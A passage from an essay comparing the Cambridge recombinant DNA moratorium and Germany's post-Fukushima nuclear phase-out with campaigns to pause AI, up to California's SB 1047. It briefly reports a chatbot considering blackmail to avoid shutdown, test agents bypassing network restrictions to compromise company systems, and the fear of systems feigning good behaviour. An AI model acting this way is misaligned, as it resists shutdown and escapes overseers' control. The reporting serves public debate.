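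Sullivan chose the members himself, so the board was not a random sample like the ones in deliberative polls. Park and Thacher admired the result but thought that another city could not count on it, because it depended on the official who chose the members. Sullivan also limited the board to the question of whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, which left out the ethics of altering living things.

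The board worked much like a jury. Its members heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, and deliberated for another 25 hours. Sheldon Krimsky, a member who later wrote a history of the controversy, noted that scientists who called the research free of risk often argued from analogy or theory and had few hard data. The board nevertheless agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead with extra precautions. It wrote in its report that no pursuit of knowledge justifies a risk to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Sunstein's critics later made the same point about consent.

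George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the board required specially weakened bacteria in P3 laboratories, a precaution he thought suitable for P4 experiments.

The council turned the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted with the other eight members for the rules. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and report unusual illnesses among staff. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments, set a fine of $200 a day and created a city committee to inspect laboratories. The rules would change whenever the NIH amended its guidelines, but the city committee had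 to approve any amendment that moved an experiment to a lower level of containment.

The moratorium lasted seven months but disrupted little research, mostly by luck. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Harvard's new laboratory would not be ready until June 1977 and that MIT's had been ready only since late December. So the ban kept a finished P3 laboratory idle for about six weeks. The rules that followed disrupted research more. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that Cambridge forbade work that the NIH guidelines allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space as far away as New York.

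### What became of the research and the industry

Cambridge Day reports that Cambridge now has 130 biotechnology companies with permits for biological research, and that recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis there or anywhere else. Many modern medicines depend on this research. If the council had adopted Vellucci's ban and other cities had copied it, patients would have missed out on a great deal, and nobody could have measured how much.

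It is harder to say whether the rules helped the industry or just failed to stop it. Scheffler argues that they helped. When Biogen looked for an American laboratory in 1980, an investor warned it about Cambridge's regulators. But its staff reported that in Cambridge the battle "has been fought", whereas nearby cities were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, sought a permit in neighboring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. Some 200 residents turned out to question the company's plans, and the city refused the permit and considered banning the research. The company moved to Boston, met fresh protests, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Banks and landlords later asked for proof that a company had passed Cambridge's review before they would lend or lease.

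Biogen told the city that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules, and worked with officials to restore and extend them. It accepted inspections and fees but resisted annual permit reviews, because it was about to spend millions on a building and feared the city might change its mind. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, also conclude that the strict ordinance anchored the industry in the city.

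Biogen's scientific advisers, however, had insisted on a site near MIT or Harvard. California's industry also grew quickly, and some firms there sought out towns with looser rules. The evidence therefore suggests that strict, stable rules did not drive away companies with strong reasons to stay, but it does not show that strict rules attract companies that could easily work elsewhere.

The politics also changed over time. In 1976 crowds overflowed the hearings, but when Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no resident came to object. Vellucci told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company in Cambridge for its taxes and jobs.

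### Germany after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and fallout from the Chernobyl accident had reached Germany in 1986. The day after the tsunami about 60,000 people formed a human chain between a reactor at Neckarwestheim and the city of Stuttgart, a protest campaigners had planned before the accident. On 14 March Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended for three months a law passed a few months earlier that let reactors run for an average of twelve more years. The federal and state governments then shut the seven oldest reactors. An eighth was already out of service.

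Merkel's party faced an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg on 27 March, and critics called the moratorium an electoral manoeuvre. If so, it failed, because her party lost power there after nearly 58 years and the Greens took the premiership.

The government sought advice from two commissions. The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of technical experts, reported in May that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been, though some were vulnerable to an airliner crash. Merkel also appointed an Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its 17 members included church leaders, academics, former politicians, a trade unionist and the head of the chemical company BASF, but nobody from the companies that ran the reactors. It worked for eight weeks and held an eleven-hour televised hearing.

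The ethics commission's members disagreed about how to judge nuclear risk. Some held that the possibility of a nuclear catastrophe ruled out nuclear power whatever the odds, a view close to Jonas's. Others weighed its risks against those of other energy sources, as Sunstein would have wanted. Both groups concluded that Germany could leave nuclear power within a decade because less dangerous alternatives existed. In their report, the members acknowledged that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risk more than it had changed the risk itself. They argued that this change was reasonable because the accident had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan.

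By the time the commission reported, Merkel had said that she wanted to leave nuclear power as soon as possible, so the commission advised mainly on how fast to do it. In Cambridge, by contrast, nobody knew in advance what the citizens' board would recommend. On 30 June the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted 513–79 to close the eight idle reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

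Defenders of this decision reply to the charge of panic that Germany had already chosen to phase out nuclear power in calmer times. In 2002, after long negotiations with the power companies, a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. Under that law, the last reactor would probably have closed in the early 2020s. Merkel's coalition overturned the schedule in 2010 after heavy lobbying by the power companies, so defenders see the later decision as a return to the earlier law, prompted by public alarm.

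The reply is strong on the question of haste, because the 2022 end date was close to that of the 2002 law, which parliament had debated without any recent disaster. It is a weaker defence of the immediate shutdown, because the older law would have let the eight reactors run until they had used up their remaining electricity allowances. It also does not address whether the 2002 policy was wise.

### What the closures cost

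The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant data and a statistical model to estimate how plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They estimated the social cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels. They concluded that policymakers would have considered the closures worthwhile only if they greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

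An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's 2019 working paper, gave a higher estimate of about $12 billion a year, or roughly €11 billion at the time. More than 70% of that came from 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). This implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life. The drop in the later version also shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

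A rough calculation, separate from theirs, tests the conclusion. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have about a 0.11% chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, well over twice the Japanese government's later estimate for Fukushima, the expected loss would be about €0.55 billion a year, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate of the cost of the closures. An accident would have to cost about €2.7 trillion for the expected loss to equal that estimate. Germany is crowded, so an accident there might cost more than in Japan, but its plants were probably also safer than Chernobyl, which had no proper containment building.

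Defenders of the phase-out dispute the comparison, pointing out that German output from renewable sources grew between 2010 and 2017 by more than nuclear output fell. They credit the phase-out with speeding up that growth. If it did, Jarvis and colleagues overstate the cost, because some of the wind and solar power would not exist without the closures. But if Germany would have built most of it anyway, the new power could have replaced coal instead of reactors. The subsidies that drove the growth dated from 2000, which supports the second view, although no one can know how much renewable power Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors.

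The right baseline for the estimate also depends on the question. The estimate measures the cost of the government's change of course if the baseline is the 2010 extension, which was the law when the alarm began. The cost is lower if the baseline is the 2002 law, because several of the eight reactors would soon have closed anyway under that law.

Other objections concern values. Someone may accept every figure and still think it wrong to leave nuclear waste to later generations. Consent, however, does not clearly favour closing reactors, because people downwind of coal plants had not agreed to breathe the smoke either. Deaths from the smoke were easier to neglect than a possible disaster on the scale of Fukushima, because no doctor could say which patients the extra coal had killed.

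### The five questions in both cases

| Question | Cambridge, 1976–77 | Germany, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the risk serious? | Yes, on the evidence then available | Yes, but a severe accident was very unlikely |
| Did the measure fit? | Yes, the rules were stricter for more hazardous work | Doubtful, since coal probably did more harm |
| Were dissent and costs heard? | Dissent yes, costs hardly | Partly, but reactor owners had no seat on the ethics commission |
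| Was there room to revise? | Yes, the rules followed changes in federal guidelines | In law yes, in practice less each year |
| Whose interests prevailed? | Universities kept the research and residents gained oversight | Opponents of nuclear power, at the expense of people near coal plants |

The length of the pauses explains little. Germany's lasted three months and Cambridge's seven, but the extra time was useful mainly because the Cambridge board spent it hearing witnesses, whereas in Germany the political commitment came first.

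Who sat on the commission mattered more, but the difference between Cambridge's ordinary citizens and Germany's eminent ones was only part of the reason. Park and Thacher point out that Cambridge's board could hear critical biologists and technicians as well as the universities' experts, so it could test each side's claims against the other's. Germany had expert knowledge too, but the government split it between a commission of reactor experts and one that considered ethics. Neither was asked to estimate how many people would die from burning coal to replace the reactors' power.

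The Cambridge board did not estimate what would be lost under each alternative either. Its members said that the universities' possible loss of funds and researchers was never an issue for them, and they regarded this as a virtue. The omission was acceptable because the rules they recommended let nearly all the research continue, but it would have been a serious fault if they had recommended a ban. A commission needs to estimate such losses most carefully when it is inclined to stop something altogether.

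Germany also gave less of a hearing to those who bore the cost of its pause. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the state had acted unlawfully when it ordered the power company RWE to shut two reactors under the moratorium, partly because the state had not given the company a proper hearing. The Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out in 2016 but ruled that the power companies deserved some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

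Cambridge could easily undo its decision. If the precautions turned out to be excessive, the NIH could relax its guidelines and the city committee could follow. The ordinance was still tied to the NIH guidelines, including later revisions, when the city amended it in 1993 (*Recombinant DNA Technology*). A future Bundestag could repeal the nuclear phase-out, but it could not easily restart reactors after their owners had let staff go and begun to dismantle them. Little choice was left by the time the energy crisis made the reactors valuable, as the short extension of 2022 shows.

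### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In an article summarised by MIT News, Michael John Gorman, the director of the MIT Museum, sees Cambridge as a model for AI, a path that "runs through the public rather than around it". As with AI, there was no past record by which to judge the danger, experts disagreed about it, the inventors had raised the alarm, and companies were beginning to see profits in the technology. Cambridge chose graded rules over a ban, and lawmakers could do the same for AI by requiring more of systems that can do more harm.

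Cambridge, however, mostly wanted to protect its own residents. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the ordinance through, said that if the city banned the research, scientists would simply do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Some did go elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, took gene cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delay in Cambridge. This still helped residents who worried about leaking sewers. But the chairman of Harvard's own biohazards committee had argued that an escaped organism would threaten the whole world, and if he was right, moving the research protected nobody. The gravest fears about AI are similar, because a system that escaped human control in one country would endanger the others too.

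Scientists could keep the 1974 moratorium by stopping their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training were not training the systems themselves.

Each reactor closure in Germany still removed the risk of an accident at that plant, even though neighbouring countries kept their reactors, including French ones near the border. A country that paused AI while its rivals continued would remove only the risk from its own companies' systems, and it might lose influence over how its rivals built theirs.

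The more useful warning from Germany is that stopping one technology can cause harm through what replaces it. Coal replaced much of the reactors' output, and its harm was familiar and easy to overlook. If a pause kept companies and governments from using the latest American models, they might turn to Chinese ones, or to older systems with worse safeguards, and a commission on AI would have to estimate those risks too. It could not use the reactor calculation above, which rests on thousands of years of combined operation and two accidents, because there is no such record for an AI that escapes human control. The commission would have to judge a costly pause on disputed probabilities, as Cambridge's board did, but with much worse consequences if it judged wrongly.

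## The 2023 pause letter and the campaigns after it

Governments imposed the pauses in Cambridge and Germany, but in March 2023 campaigners asked AI companies to pause voluntarily and wanted governments to step in only if the companies would not.

### The letter and the one-sentence statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every leading developer. The letter proposed that companies and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, while governments created regulators, tracked large concentrations of computing power and made developers liable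 for harm.

The institute appealed to several feelings. It asked whether companies should be free to flood people with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs or build minds that might replace humanity, and it promised "a long AI summer" of benefits if everyone stopped to prepare. It also objected to unelected technology leaders making such decisions, the same point about consent that Cambridge's review board had made. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. Early signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

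The letter's demand was poorly matched to the danger. Nobody could reliably predict whether a new model would be more powerful than GPT-4, and the institute proposed no other threshold, such as a limit on computing power. It wanted rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" but did not say what should happen if six months was too short to write them.

No laboratory paused. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI could therefore have joined a short pause with little disruption to its work, just as Cambridge's moratorium disrupted Harvard little while the university's laboratory was unfinished. Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date.

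Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers the institute had cited in support. The letter's first reference was a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They replied that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harm companies were already doing, and that regulators should focus on the companies.

The second appeal did not repeat the demand for a pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included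 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

In its *Statement on AI Risk*, the center explained that people found it difficult to voice these concerns and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, it was trying to make stating a belief less risky to one's reputation. That can free people to say what they already think, or start a cascade among people who have no grounds of their own for the belief. Most of the signatories had such grounds. But the statement was brief and did not require signatories to do anything, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could all sign it.

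### What governments did and what lasted

No government ordered a pause in training. The closest step was Italy's order of 31 March 2023, which stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. But the regulator acted on privacy grounds after a data leak, and the service returned within a month.

Governments acted in other ways. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that no model then in public use had reached. Two days later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Britain and the United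 States each set up an institute to test advanced models.

The best evidence of the campaigners' influence is that leaders repeated their words. Sunak responded publicly to the extinction statement within days, saying that his government was looking at the matter carefully. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. A dozen members of that parliament had already answered the March letter. They shared some of its concerns, rejected what they found alarmist, and asked for a summit of world leaders.

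Other causes also contributed. ChatGPT had reached the public in November 2022 and would have put AI on the agenda without any letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Biden's advisers were already meeting company heads before the May statement, and one of them later told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries. The letters probably explain why officials talked so much about catastrophe in 2023 and, in part, why the summit took place, but they do not explain regulation in general. The Decoder concluded that the pause letter "had no impact on the pace of the industry".

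Much of the response did not last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The next month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of a follow-up summit in Paris. In June the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. New Humanist, a British magazine, points out that no legislature created either institute. The AI Act, which European legislators debated for three years, is still law.

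This complicates the fourth of the five questions, whether the government can revise its decision. An executive order is easy to revise, but a new government that does not share the alarm can revise it just as easily, whether or not the evidence has changed.

### From signatures to marches

For about a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and officials to take AI risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). After 2023, some groups decided that experts' agreement was not enough. They had tried what Culpepper calls quiet politics and now wanted voters' attention.

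PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development. Some of its work has been narrow. In 2025 its British branch protested that Google DeepMind had released a model before publishing the model's full safety report, although Google had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. About 60 British parliamentarians then signed a letter making the same complaint, which anyone could check without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

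The movement's marches are still small. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported that more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta in February 2026, and that hundreds marched again in November. One marcher, a 33-year-old called Chris, admitted that his fear "sounds very crazy and very science fiction" and cited experts who shared it. He still felt he risked ridicule, which is some evidence that belief in extinction risk is not spreading through a reputational cascade outside the movement.

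In September 2025, a few campaigners went further and held hunger strikes. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month and demanded that the company stop. In London, Michaël Trazzi and later Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi stopped after about a week on medical advice. He had wanted Demis Hassabis, the company's head, to say that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same.

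Trazzi's demand fitted the problem better than the 2023 letter. A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals agree, so it answers the objection that a company pausing alone would fall behind. Hassabis did not make the promise during the hunger strike. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company paused, and he said he thought so. Nobody can tell whether the hunger strike influenced his answer, since he had long said he would prefer slower progress.

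ControlAI, a British group, began with legislators. It briefs them one at a time and asks each to sign a statement that superintelligent systems would threaten national security and that Britain should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. According to a reader's comment on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, 112 signed. About 35 were members of the 650-member House of Commons, and the others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. That is a good result for a very small team, but a signature commits a legislator to less than a vote does, and ministers had not introduced a bill by late 2026.

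The group also pays popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the group's own videos drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a sponsored episode, leans towards thinking it is "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

### A ban, a declaration and 60 video makers

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further than a pause and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The signatories, listed in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, ranged from Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher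 who signed, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for safety measures.

| Appeal | What it demanded | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Halt training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 signatures |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | More than 350 signatories at release |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban it until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | More than 15,000 signatures on the first day, later 134,015 |
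| Team Human, October 2026 | Slow AI worldwide through international agreements | More than 60 video makers at launch |

The conditions make the 2025 demand easier to revise than a plain ban, but nobody is responsible for declaring them met. A government could not tell when enough scientists agreed, or whether a poll, a referendum or an election should count as public acceptance. Requiring public acceptance at least gives the public a say in a decision that the 2023 letter left to experts.

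In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people from churches, trade unions, and the political left and right to a secret meeting in New Orleans, according to The Verge Today (2026). The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March. It has 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, including mandatory labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The declaration also contains the ban on superintelligence. Alongside the declaration, the institute spent $8 million on "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign in five states.

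Two petitions for this declaration present it differently. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the campaigning organisation Ekō angrily tells readers that billionaires are treating the world as a laboratory "and we are their test subjects", and links to the full text. *Sign If You Agree*, posted on Change.org in August, opens with people's control over their personal data and mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. Someone who signs it out of concern for privacy also supports a prohibition that the petition does not describe. Campaigners who later counted such signatures as support for the prohibition would misreport what the signers meant.

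The same caution applies to larger numbers. In September, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported that millions support human control of AI, but people can want that without wanting any development to stop. Team Human, a campaign that started on 3 October, advertises that its video makers have more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) explains that this figure does not count unique people or signatures. The video makers were not paid to join, though some have separate sponsorship from the Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign.

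The center also ran a songwriting contest about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes. Bosko Kante, whose organisation co-hosted it, said in the Center for AI Safety's announcement that a policy paper can describe what AI might do but that "a song makes you feel it". Krause and Roeser would not object to that. But the winning song was about what people lose when machines make art, and feeling that loss gives a listener no reason to prefer an international slowdown to, say, stronger copyright.

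### Violence and the groups' response

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of a threat from a former member of Stop AI, a group known for blocking the company's doors. Stop AI said that he had renounced non-violence and assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's funds. It had expelled him and warned the police.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on how superintelligence could destroy humanity. The suspect had also joined PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

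Two incidents are too few to show how often such warnings lead to violence, and the book's argument is no less likely to be true because a violent man read it. But the warnings do carry a particular risk, because a disturbed person who believes everyone is about to die can conclude that anything is permitted. Groups that state the danger starkly therefore have more reason than others to tell frightened people what they can usefully do, and to act early against members who turn to threats, as Stop AI did.

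New Humanist treats Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for airstrikes on rogue data centres as a sign of what may follow if regulation fails. Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty, not private violence. But a government that took his advice could start a war, so the proposal needs at least as much public scrutiny as private violence does.

### Whether to say "extinction"

Campaigners disagree about whether to tell the public their greatest fears. Yudkowsky and Soares say they should. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on their book's website, they criticise people who fear superintelligence but campaign on lost jobs or data centres' water use. They call this dishonest and expect it to backfire, because people notice when someone argues from a concern that isn't their main one. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* likewise urges policy groups to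 mention extinction whenever they meet a legislator.

Others want to start from what people already feel. In message tests, warnings about jobs and children did far better than warnings about extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that such grievances may be how to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the publication that people feel these things now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI's success with parliamentarians to talking about extinction, but calls this the wrong way to build public pressure.

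One way to judge these methods is to ask whether each would still work if the people it moved knew what the campaigners believed, wanted and had done. Immanuel Kant proposed a version of this test for politics, in which a policy is unjust if it would fail once made public. The test helps judge whether a method respects people, because a citizen who would withdraw her support on learning the facts has been used, even if the cause is good.

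Plain talk of extinction is acceptable if it is accurate. Drew Spartz, a co-founder of Team Human, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The researchers had tested whether models would let a man die, but in a scenario designed to leave few other choices. A viewer who saw only the title would have learned something false about how chatbots behave.

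Campaigning on jobs is defensible if the campaigners care about jobs and propose measures that would protect them, but not if they only hope that worried workers will elect legislators who then pass rules on bioweapons and runaway systems. Those rules could leave the workers' jobs as exposed as before. Talking to legislators about extinction and to voters about jobs creates a related problem, because voters then cannot judge whether their representatives are doing what they asked. Campaigners can avoid this by publishing their whole case and varying only which part they mention first.

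Some of the recruiting is cruder. Irreplaceable's *Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?* (2026) is presented as a poll. It quotes an Anthropic researcher who finds the possibility that AI could kill everyone "frighteningly real", asks whether this makes the reader more worried, and collects contact details. It had 122 signers in late September. The answers can't measure public opinion because the question comes right after a frightening quotation.

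Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who thinks the alarm about AI is misplaced, draws a distinction similar to Yudkowsky's. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever messages will turn people against AI. Campaigners can test messages honestly, just as teachers try several explanations, but they become dishonest when they use the results to decide which beliefs to admit.

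### Waiting for an accident

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that preventing "warning shots", AI accidents serious enough to alarm the public but not catastrophic, could make extinction more likely, because a public that never sees harm will not support a ban on dangerous research. They suggest it might be better to let these accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

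Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred answer them in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They doubt that anyone is justified in raising the chance of serious harm now for the sake of a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. Accidents are also unpredictable. Companies can describe a small one as a glitch that engineers will fix, and a very large one may come too late. There may be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

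Arithmetic makes the first objection stronger. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people and extinction would kill the eight billion now alive. If only the number of lives counts, letting the accident happen is worthwhile when it has more than a one in eight million chance of leading to a ban that prevents extinction. This reasoning would justify allowing almost any accident, however cruel, for the same reason that almost any technology failed Jonas's rule when the possible loss was infinite. People who accept it need a separate limit on what they may do to others.

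Allowing an accident is very different from responding to one that nobody chose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described this as a warning about more capable agents, and the November marchers could cite it. Campaigners who describe such an incident accurately pass the test of publicity, and the incident partly answers the fear that no warning would come. Insiders can also raise the alarm without an accident. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race to superintelligence, and several researchers from leading companies backed him, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

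### Waiting for mass unemployment

Sterri and Skjelbred propose instead using the anger of people who lose their jobs to AI. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and unions can organise across borders better than a small circle of safety experts can. Workers would demand a freeze on AI to protect their jobs, and the freeze would also protect humanity from extinction.

The strategy requires job losses to come quickly. If the losses are gradual, some workers find other jobs, governments quiet discontent with small concessions, and the remaining workers blame themselves for not learning new skills. The focus groups behind the 2025 message test had already suggested the same. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and they accept the uncomfortable consequence that campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose policies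 that soften it, such as taxes on AI or a basic income.

They defend this by pointing out that business ethics normally allows firms to replace workers with machines, because nearly everyone benefits in the long run. But a firm that automates wants cheaper production, and would be just as pleased if every dismissed worker found a better job the next day. A campaigner using this strategy needs the worker to suffer, because that suffering produces the ban. This makes the strategy much closer to allowing an accident than they admit.

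By its proponents' own account, the strategy also fails the test of publicity, because workers would be unlikely to follow people who had helped to put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore imagine one group speeding up automation while another builds the coalition against it. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the plan becoming known and failing as a result. A citizen who joined such a movement would be acting on a grievance that the movement's allies had deliberately made worse.

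A revolt over job losses might not produce the right law. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, raise tensions between countries and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. Dangerous models might also exist in laboratories long before companies had replaced enough workers to cause a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred reply to this second objection that investors will stop paying for research unless products earn money in the meantime. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker if AI speeds up AI research inside the companies, since the most capable systems could then be far ahead of anything most employers use. Labour leaders could draw a simpler lesson from the paper, that unions and safety groups share an interest in some rules and can say so openly.

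### Whom the warnings serve

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders shared Bender and Gebru's worry about distraction. In *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, October 2023), they added that the rules Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were asking for would be expensive to follow and would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. When Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since warning that a product might end the world implies that the product is powerful.

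The theory that extinction warnings help AI companies by advertising their products and distracting from present harm is plausible for 2023, though experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that such warnings reduce individuals' concern about present harm. The theory explains 2026 less well. By then Meta and OpenAI were backing political groups that attacked the "doomers", and companies do not usually fund attacks on their own advertising. Those groups claim that the regulation would favour Anthropic, so rival companies can disagree about who would profit from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Washington Post that many safety advocates are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

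New Humanist makes the opposite criticism, that fear could influence the law too much. It describes a moral panic in which an elite makes its private fears everyone's problem, quotes speculative probabilities and presses legislators to rush through laws that outlast the fear. It suggests that preventing extinction can become a "sacred value" that people refuse to weigh against anything else, so that judicial review and expiry dates come to seem inessential.

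Calling the alarm a panic assumes that it is out of proportion to the danger, which is what people disagree about. The warning about procedure does not depend on that assumption, and it applies to the institute's own demands, because a moratorium that governments impose "if such a pause cannot be enacted quickly" leaves little time for hearings. New Humanist also acknowledges the opposite failure, in which industry lobbying weakens rules that most voters want. Judging by the record from 2023 to 2025, lobbying and a change of government shaped the law more than panic did.

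Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said that the money pouring into both camps had led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to either embrace or push back against, while AI's effects on civil rights got too little attention. Her organisation still endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as did PauseAI and ControlAI.

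## Two kinds of AI law in California, for frontier models and for children's chatbots

As federal officials abandoned their first rules on advanced AI, California legislators wrote laws about two of its dangers. Some bills dealt with catastrophes that frontier models might cause, which had no identifiable victims. Others dealt with chatbots that teenagers confide in, and parents whose children had died campaigned for these bills. On each subject, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill and signed a milder one. Comparing the two histories helps show what strong public feeling adds to lawmaking, though the subjects differ in other ways too. Chatbots were already on sale and their makers faced lawsuits, whereas the catastrophes were forecasts.

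### SB 1047 and the fears on both sides

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an early version would have asked developers for a "positive safety determination", meaning a reasonable belief that a model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Legislators later replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law.

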